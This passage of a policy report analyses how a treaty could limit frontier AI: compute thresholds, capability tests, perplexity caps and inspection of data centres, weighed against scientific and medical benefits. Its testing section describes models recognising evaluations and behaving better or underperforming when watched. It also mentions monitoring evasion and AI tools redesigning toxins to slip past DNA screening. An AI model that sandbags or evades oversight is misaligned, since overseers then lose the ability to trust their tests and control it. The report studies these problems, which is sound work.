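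Biological design tools propose new molecules or genetic sequences with a requested property. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, reported using the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame three strains of bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. Such mixtures could eventually help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

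Evo was trained on DNA instead of ordinary text, so it is broad within biology but can't write software or run a business. It is also small by frontier standards. The largest Evo 2 model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about one forty-fifth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

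Physicists have good evidence on general-purpose models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. One problem requires finding a paper about a black-hole model in five dimensions, reworking its equations for four, and solving them numerically while handling the points where they break down. This took a co-author of the black-hole paper about a day. Two of the weaker AI models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

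OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Two Chinese models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. Each agent attempted the set only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 49 and 27 is large. Near-perfect accuracy on these problems required a general-purpose frontier model.

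The gap is smaller on *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing and extending published physics research. On its "Discover" tasks, which cover 29 papers, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 130 out of 153, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 140. Physicists without access to the best model would lose something, but perhaps not much on this kind of work.

The clearest case of agents running a research project comes from cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. It was meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a group of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

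HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack HAWK, but nobody knew whether this was possible. The agents read the literature, ran computational experiments and exchanged messages. One agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, a second made it work, and eventually both agreed. Their attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but their keys would have had to double in size to be as secure as intended.

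Mythos Preview is a general-purpose frontier model, and the project used its broad abilities. It is less clear that the discovery depended on AI. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thought only a modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

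### Aguirre's three-part test

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, has proposed a way to keep most of these benefits while closing off the most dangerous systems. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the gravest risks come from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems lacking at least one of the three are much easier to control. He defines "strong" for each property:

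- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also counts if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 and image classifiers do not.
- Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies and AlphaFold does not.
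- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong properties a system has determines its risk tier. Some tiers require a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
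|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, and may include a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a bound on major harm, plus an off switch nobody can remove |
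| RT-4 | Also above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap |

Only the top tier is an outright ban, and computing power triggers it. Aguirre would discourage the triple combination mainly through liability. A developer of such a system would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer had not been negligent, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid this stricter liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was provably safe.

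AlphaFold is in RT-1 by Aguirre's examples. The mammogram software would be too, and Evo probably belongs there as well. The agents that solved the physics problems are plausibly in RT-3, because they work for hours without supervision, cover dozens of specialties and match experts in many of them. Selling GPT-6 Astra as a chatbot would not move it to a lower tier, since anyone can easily turn it into an agent with ordinary software.

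When Aguirre published the test in March 2025, he could not name an existing example of full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as matching or beating top experts at essentially all mental work. Astra may still fall short of that, because matching experts on well-defined physics problems is not the same as doing all their work. But strength in all three properties is a lower standard, and a product that physicists can use for a few dollars a problem now seems to meet it. A treaty that adopted the test today would therefore restrict tools that scientists already rely on, which the original proposal mostly did not.

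*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, describes the AI systems he would build instead. Narrow systems could be superhuman at their tasks, and general systems could work at a human level. People could combine components into a more capable system as long as they could monitor and understand how the parts worked together. He argues that there is no need to build an AI nuclear physicist, because human ones exist and better tools would make them more productive.

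### Amodei's virtual biologist

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticises the habit of thinking about AI in biology as a way to analyse data. He expects the largest gains to come from a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents new methods. He forecasts that such systems could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

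Amodei starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are broad techniques for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. They often come years later than they could have. For example, scientists took about 25 years to adapt CRISPR after first noticing the underlying system in bacteria. And they often begin as small projects that few people think are promising, so money is not the main constraint.

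Amodei accepts that intelligence has limits, since cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He therefore predicts a tenfold acceleration and doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. He calls AlphaFold a proof of principle for his view, while conceding that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Aguirre can cite AlphaFold just as easily, because it is the kind of system he would leave unrestricted.

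The forecast depends most on inferring a general rate from a few past discoveries. CRISPR looks obvious in hindsight, but many other bacterial curiosities led nowhere, and the essay doesn't count them. Perhaps a brilliant researcher could have told CRISPR apart from the others, but it may have required years of experiments.

### What the evidence of 2026 supports

Results in mathematics have so far supported Amodei's view. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents, sometimes prompted by people with no formal mathematical training, have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the "dying percolation conjecture". Anthropic adds that Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture, that researchers at Google used Gemini to resolve several of Paul Erdős's open problems, and that OpenAI's GPT resolved another, the unit distance conjecture. Claude, Gemini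 and GPT are all general-purpose, so a treaty that permitted only narrow tools would probably have delayed some of these results.

But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. In theoretical physics, which also needs little equipment, autonomous agents had produced no notable breakthrough by October 2026, despite scoring almost perfectly on well-defined calculations. Chandra and colleagues suggest that agents struggle with the work that comes before such a calculation. Physicists must first choose a theory and a question, and they often have to replace an impossible question with an easier one that is still interesting. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at changing direction in this way, and the new problems they propose tend to focus on details a person would find dull. The researchers acknowledge that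 they cannot quantify this and that others may have found otherwise.

Ducas makes a similar point about HAWK. He says the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, because researchers already know where they want to go. This supports Aguirre's picture of human scientists with powerful tools, at least for now, but not his preference for narrow tools, because the physics agents needed broad abilities to read the literature, adapt the equations and write the code.

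The physics results also suggest separating two parts of Aguirre's definition of autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision and the freedom to act on the world. Chandra and colleagues tested every agent a second time without internet access. Astra's score fell from 49 to 46, Opus 5.5 stayed at 46, and GLM 5.3 did better offline. The agents still worked for long periods without supervision, but in a closed environment where they could not buy anything, open accounts or contact anyone. The HAWK agents also worked in a sandbox, with mathematical software and access to published papers. For theoretical work, a treaty could deny agents most of the freedom to act on the world with little harm to science. Laboratory work is harder to confine because someone or something has to order and handle materials.

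Medicine has the weakest record so far. No drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market when Transformer reviewed the field in 2026, although investors had put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Amodei himself wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises. The Transformer article attributes the slow progress to missing data. Nobody has a cancer database comparable to the one that trained AlphaFold, because cancer is more than 200 diseases, measuring the contents of a cell kills it, and old laboratory records are often unusable. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a longevity company, says robots still struggle with the small real-time judgements that laboratory work requires.

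This weakens the claim that a treaty would already be depriving patients of cures. It does not refute Amodei's forecast, which starts only once a much more capable system exists.

### Beneficial work that is also dangerous

A medical or scientific purpose does not make a system safe. In 2022, researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported that they had reversed one preference in their software so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. Making a molecule is much harder than designing one, so the results did not amount to 40,000 new weapons. But a rule based on purpose would have classified the software as medical both before and after the change.

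Biological design tools raise the same problem. Companies that make DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs missed them. The team worked with the screening companies on a fix before publishing, but the updated programs still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work. Evo 2's developers tried to reduce the risk earlier, by leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the model's training data. This is a sensible precaution, but the model's weights are public, so the developers can't control what data others train it on later.

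Aguirre's test suits these tools poorly because it measures how hard a system would be to control, and someone could use an easily controlled design tool to cause an epidemic. A biological design tool can be strong in only one of his three properties, which puts it in RT-1, with no requirements before training. Aguirre's *Engineering the future* does warn that capable tools could replace the team of chemists that a malicious person would otherwise have to hire, and it calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release publicly. A treaty that used his test would need a separate rule on misuse.

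The HAWK attack was both a scientific result and a security risk. Cryptographers look for weaknesses in a proposed standard to decide whether to trust it, and this discovery kept a flawed design from being adopted. An attacker could use the same mathematics to recover a key with less computation. The person running the agents had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. More people can therefore do this kind of work, which is good for science but worrying for security.

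No harm followed, partly because nobody was using HAWK yet and partly because of how Anthropic handled the result. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, before publishing on July 28. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme the next day. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers have not settled what to do if a model breaks a system that banks or governments already depend on.

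A ban on such research would not obviously make anyone safer. Since a person found much the same attack within days, the weakness would not have stayed hidden for long, and the next finder might have kept it secret. Conditions on how researchers handle dangerous results seem more useful. A permit for AI research in cryptography could require researchers to tell the affected designers first, keep the details secure and delay publication until users have had time to switch.

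However, such conditions would be slow to apply. In the same project, Claude took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it is still far from practical and does not threaten the full standard. Two researchers who were not cryptography experts needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A treaty body that had to judge whether each result was safe to publish would soon have a long backlog.

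### Who would pay for a delay

Restricting general-purpose models would probably delay some treatments. The number of treatments and the length of the delay depend on which part of medical research is slow. A drug might take 4 years of laboratory research and 7 years of trials. If AI made the research ten times faster but left the trials unchanged, the drug would arrive after 7.4 years instead of 11. Patients would get it 3.6 years sooner, which is a lot but not a tenfold acceleration. AI could also help laboratories develop ten drugs at once, and ten times as many might then reach patients if hospitals could find enough volunteers for the trials. Amodei's forecast is mainly about the number of advances, while his critics mostly emphasise the wait for each one, so both could be right.

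Amodei argues that trials would speed up too. He says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months because the vaccines worked so well. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, told Transformer that a better drug doesn't shorten the time needed to prove that it works. To learn whether patients stay free of cancer for five years, doctors have to wait five years. The vaccine example is less helpful for such trials because infections during a pandemic happen within weeks. Reliable early signs of success, such as a substance in the blood that predicts survival, would shorten the wait, but researchers need data from slow trials to find them.

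Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Future of Life Institute's Futures Program, questions whether intelligence is the main obstacle to medical progress. In *How AI Can, and Can’t, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky describes American healthcare as a coordination failure that everyone involved can see but nobody can escape. For any medical problem, Javorsky would ask whether a lack of intelligence is holding back a solution and, if so, whether current AI can already supply what is missing. Only problems that need more intelligence than current AI can supply would count as a loss from forgoing superintelligence. This is a good way to sort the claims, but it probably understates the loss, because a much more capable system might also help with obstacles that are not strictly about intelligence, for example by designing better trials.

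Any delay would mainly harm people who are already ill or soon will be. More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, or nearly 10 million a year. The losses from delay are hard to see because nobody can identify the patients an undiscovered drug would have saved. Caution would benefit everyone otherwise exposed to the risk, including healthy people and people not yet born.

Aguirre admits that slower cures are "a real cost", but argues that people can still build more powerful systems later, once they know how to do so safely, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. He adds that "almost everyone" would still enjoy the rewards. That is too optimistic, because if the delay were long enough, tens of millions of people would die before the rewards arrived.

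Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, an essay for The Atlantic, she still argues for slowing AI down, and Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure". Her view shows that not all patients want AI to move as fast as possible. But she can accept the risk of delay only for herself, and someone with six months to live can't wait for a later cure.

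Whether a halt would save lives overall depends on how many deaths AI would otherwise prevent and how much the halt would lower the risk of catastrophe. As a rough calculation, suppose a halt lasts five years and AI would have prevented a tenth of cancer deaths in each of those years. About 5 million people would then die whom AI would have saved. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the halt would still save lives on average as long as it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.06 percentage points. If AI would instead have prevented half of all deaths from any cause, or about 30 million a year, the number of people who die because of the halt rises to 150 million, and the break-even point rises to about 1.9 percentage points.

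People who expect the most from AI therefore have the strongest reason to object to a halt, but many of them, including Amodei, also think the risks are serious. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for caution. It also assumes that a halt reduces the danger. If five years pass and nobody has learned how to build these systems more safely, the halt will have delayed treatments for patients and only postponed the danger.

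A treaty would do much less harm to medicine and science if it froze capabilities at their present level instead of withdrawing models that scientists already use. Hospitals would keep their scan-reading models, biologists their design tools, and physicists an agent that solves 49 problems out of 50. Patients whose diseases still lack a promising line of research would have the most to lose from a freeze, because current models are worst at finding one and a more capable model might be able to.

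## What can be measured: training compute, tests and inspections

A treaty that froze AI capabilities at their present level would need a way to tell when a new system exceeded it. Inspectors cannot yet apply the simplest rule, which would be to name a dangerous capability and check for it before anyone builds the system. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a planned model will predict text, but not whether it will be able to run a research programme or break into a server. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this uncertainty as a reason to set limits low. Drafters therefore rely on stand-ins that inspectors can measure and that roughly track capability.

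### Counting operations

Training compute is the most common proxy for dangerous capabilities. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states prohibit building, possessing or using AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Developers of systems above 10²¹ operations would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. The treaty would have taken GPT-4 off the market, because OpenAI had used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it before releasing it earlier that year. The draft describes its thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and requires states to review them at least once a year.

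Even the word "operation" needs a definition. Miotti's draft counts 32-bit operations, which use 32 binary digits for each number. Developers now do most training arithmetic with 16 or 8 digits, so a company could argue that its largest run contained hardly any of the operations the treaty counts.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. The agreement would leave existing models in use and restrict new training. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* adds a ban on post-training above 10²³ operations. States would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

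An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 16 of them, the chip limit, perform at most 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, they would take about 630,000 seconds, or just over a week, to reach the threshold of 10²² operations. Real training runs often achieve about half of the chips' top speed, which would extend the time to about two weeks.

| Operations | Rule in the MIRI agreement | 16 H100s at top speed | 16 H100s at half speed |
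|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins | 7 days | 15 days |
| 10²³ | Ban on post-training | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on all training | 2 years | 4 years |

Someone with the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities could therefore evade monitoring within weeks, but would need years to exceed the main ban. The limit on post-training gives less protection, because a developer can reach it in a few months. It is probably lower than the main limit because anyone who downloads a published model starts with most of the training already done. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Another 10²³ operations would add only 2.5 percent to its training compute, but could make it much better at a chosen skill.

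### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of *C* operations *t* years from now would match a run of *C* × 3ᵗ operations today. After three years, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one 27 times as large today, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, with no change in the treaty's wording. MIRI proposed the same 10²⁴ limit two years after Miotti did, so its limit was about nine times looser.

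To keep capability constant, states would have to lower the limit instead. It would be 3.7 × 10²² after three years and 10²², where monitoring begins today, after a little over four. The chip limit would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to 0.6 of one after three years and 0.2 after four. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by the fourth year inspectors would have to consider ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. This is the main reason their agreement also restricts research into better algorithms.

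Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a more recent jump. Magic, a company that builds coding models, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting text with about one fiftieth of the operations, at a cost of about $500,000. At a steady threefold gain a year, a fiftyfold gain would take three and a half years. A Magic run ten times larger, at roughly MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, beat every open base model on the same kind of test. Because base models have had no post-training, Magic's system might not be as good an agent, but the result shows how much a developer can now do near a limit that MIRI chose in 2025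 to stop progress.

High compute thresholds already miss some frontier models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶ operations, so if the disclosure is accurate, it excludes these models.

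In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to matter. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure matters less for a limit as low as MIRI's, because a run just under 10²⁶ operations would still be almost a hundred times that limit and would take 16 H100s about 200 years.

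### What the number leaves out

The number of operations used to train a model does not show what it learned, because the arithmetic is the same whether the training data are English words, lines of code or DNA letters. Evo 2, a specialised biological design tool, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice MIRI's limit, so a limit on compute alone would ban it. The same limit would allow a monitored developer to train Magic's base model for general text and code, which took around 10²³ operations.

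Inspectors could distinguish specialised models from general-purpose ones by examining the training data. MIRI's agreement requires developers to report their code, data and estimated operations for every monitored run, and an international technical body could authorise specialised runs for purposes such as medicine. DNA sequences are easy to recognise in training data. The check is less useful for a medical assistant trained on general text and then on medical journals, because it is a general-purpose model even if its developer calls it specialised.

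The count also omits much of what happens after pretraining, the first large training run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The pace picked up in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. A treaty can count post-training operations too, as MIRI's does, but a small number of them can have a large effect.

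### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind in which evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps in a biological attack. Only some of the novices have access to the model, and the difference in success rates between the two groups shows how much it helps. Other tests give the model itself tasks that bear directly on recursive self-improvement (RSI) or autonomous replication, such as speeding up training code or copying itself to another computer.

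Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the evaluators may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing time. Developers often get better results from an old model by improving the software around it. If a treaty accepted a failed test as proof of safety, companies would have an incentive to test badly.

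Tests also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI, a newsletter, tracks scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, a model that hasn't trained on the answers can hardly score above 93 percent. A treaty limit of 90 percent set in 2020 would have looked strict, but by 2025 the test could no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. The treaty's technical body would have to keep writing harder tests and keep them secret, since a developer could train on any that leaked.

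A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. AI models can recognise tests without such programming, because tests often look artificial. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, models read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human judges.

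If a model detects that it is being tested, it could behave better than usual in a test of conduct or perform below its ability in a test of capability, which would make the results unreliable. It can also wrongly identify a situation as a test, as Claude Mythos 5 often did in the reruns of the UK AI Security Institute's July incident.

Evaluators can partly address these problems. They can build tests from records of real work, so that fewer details look artificial. To detect hidden abilities, they can briefly train the model on correct answers and check whether its score rises more than that little training could explain. This requires access to the weights, which companies seldom give outsiders. The method also can't test how a model tends to behave, because training it to behave differently changes the behavior being tested.

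Even a perfect test can only be run once a model exists, and by then someone could steal the model or its developer could use it internally. MIRI's agreement gives tests a supporting role. During a monitored training run, inspectors can ask for the model's data at agreed checkpoints and pause the run if the results alarm them. The technical body can also test finished models to update the compute thresholds. If it found that a model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations could automate much of AI research, it would have grounds to lower the ban's threshold below that figure.

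### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that falls between compute and tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each fragment of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next, then

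log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a model gave the three correct fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity, which engineers call the loss, is 1.39, and its perplexity is *e* to that power, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments. Lower values mean better predictions.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

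OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the measure a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity has advantages over compute as the basis for a limit. Better pretraining algorithms don't weaken a perplexity limit, because it still applies if a company reaches a loss of 0.76 with a third of the usual operations. Loss also falls gradually during a run, and engineers watch it throughout, so a developer could stop before reaching the limit. A limit based on ordinary text and code would also leave most specialised scientific models unrestricted. Evo 2, for example, learned from DNA and would predict English very badly, however many operations its training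 took.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing limits on it. The most important is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

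| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan also argues that companies could cheat with almost no drawback by changing how they train so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. A limit on pretraining would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

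*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of cheating, in which a company builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, which would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would find it hard to distinguish subtler versions from honest changes in method, such as a new way of dividing text into fragments. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they could not use. This "overhang" would let capabilities leap ahead if the limit ended or someone stole the discoveries. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a competent third party judges compliance, because it would slow progress somewhat and could be improved later.

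In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with public weights and found that, among models of equal perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as the frontier for such models, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75. On that evidence, a perplexity cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies. A cap would also give them a reason to put more effort into everything it doesn't cover.

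Kaplan's figures are enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit, but it could still be useful alongside a limit on post-training, since each covers the other's largest gap. Kaplan wants to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to have auditors inside the companies check the numbers. This would also require agreement on one set of test texts. OpenAI and Anthropic currently each measure loss on their own data, so their figures can't be compared directly.

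### Telling training from inference

All of these limits depend on inspectors knowing what the chips are doing. In MIRI's plan, governments would first locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the monitored facilities, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips. The inspectors would first determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

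Network traffic is the clearest sign of whether chips are training a model or running one. In a large training run, groups of chips each process part of a batch of data and then exchange corrections for every parameter. For a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, that is 400 gigabytes per group after every batch. In inference, each group runs its own copy of the model and sends little to the others. An answer of a thousand text fragments is only a few kilobytes.

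Inspectors could exploit this difference by limiting the speed of the connections between groups, an option MIRI mentions. Sending 400 gigabytes over a link of 25 gigabits a second takes 128 seconds. Training on 15 trillion fragments in batches of 15 million requires a million exchanges, so the chips would spend about four years waiting for data. The limit would barely affect a hospital using the same facility for inference. However, some newer methods let groups train separately for about 500 batches between exchanges, which would cut the wait to about three days. MIRI's agreement would restrict research on distributed training.

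Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of the computing is inference, in which the model generates attempts at tasks. To check for it, inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. If the fingerprint of a hospital's model is the same in March as in January, nobody has trained that copy. But the operator could have saved the model's answers and used them to train another model elsewhere.

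### What declarations and reruns can show

A developer's declaration is much more useful if inspectors can check it by repeating part of the training. The developer saves the model at regular points during training, along with the code and data for each segment in between. Inspectors choose segments at random, rerun them on trusted chips and compare the results with the saved versions. The results won't match exactly because of small rounding differences, so inspectors need an agreed tolerance.

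Inspectors can check a developer's account of a training run without repeating the whole run. Suppose a developer divided a run into 1,000 segments and lied about 50 of them. Rerunning 60 random segments would catch at least one lie about 95 percent of the time, using 6 percent of the original computing. The same method works for inference if the operator records requests and the settings that produced each answer, although a hospital's records would contain patients' data.

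Reruns can confirm that declared work took place, but they cannot rule out undeclared work. To do that, inspectors have to account for all of the chips' time. Ten thousand H100s at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the accounts are accurate to 1 percent, the unexplained remainder could be 1.3 × 10²³ operations, more than MIRI would allow for post-training. Inspectors of large facilities would therefore also need cameras, surprise visits and informants, much like nuclear inspectors at a large plutonium plant.

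### The hardest workload to classify

A data centre might run two copies of the same model, one helping a hospital rewrite its scheduling software and the other helping an AI company rewrite its training software. The weights, chips, arithmetic, power consumption and pattern of network traffic would all be identical. Only the text would differ, and even that may be similar, because both jobs are mostly reading code, editing it and running tests. To tell the jobs apart, an inspector would have to read the requests or trust a program to classify them. Reading them would expose medical records and trade secrets, and a company could still divide its research into tasks that look like ordinary maintenance.

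Scher and colleagues wanted to halt training before anyone built a model that could substantially automate AI research, because once such a model existed, a treaty would have to control inference as well, with "more invasive measures". Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's model-development work in August 2026, so such a model may already exist.

AI research requires experiments, and many experiments are training runs. Agents at an AI company have reason to start hundreds of small training jobs, unlike agents at a hospital. Inspectors could therefore look for agents doing AI research by recording which ones can send work to training chips, without reading most of what the agents write. This would identify both directed experimenters and research leads, but it would not show whether a person or the AI had chosen the experiments. It would also miss experiments that an agent ran on a cluster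 too small to be monitored.

No single method covers all the categories a treaty might restrict or protect.

| Method | Large general-purpose training | AI-led AI research | Unauthorised acquisition or replication | Protected medicine and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Detects size, not generality | No | No | Cannot identify it |
| Capability tests | Only after training has produced a model | Show ability, not use | Show ability, and some conduct | Show whether a model is narrow |
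| Perplexity | Detects better pretraining | No | No | Separates models of DNA or images from models of text |
| Workload inspection | Yes, in monitored facilities | Detects experiments, but not who chose them | Rarely | Identifies it from training data, but seldom from inference |

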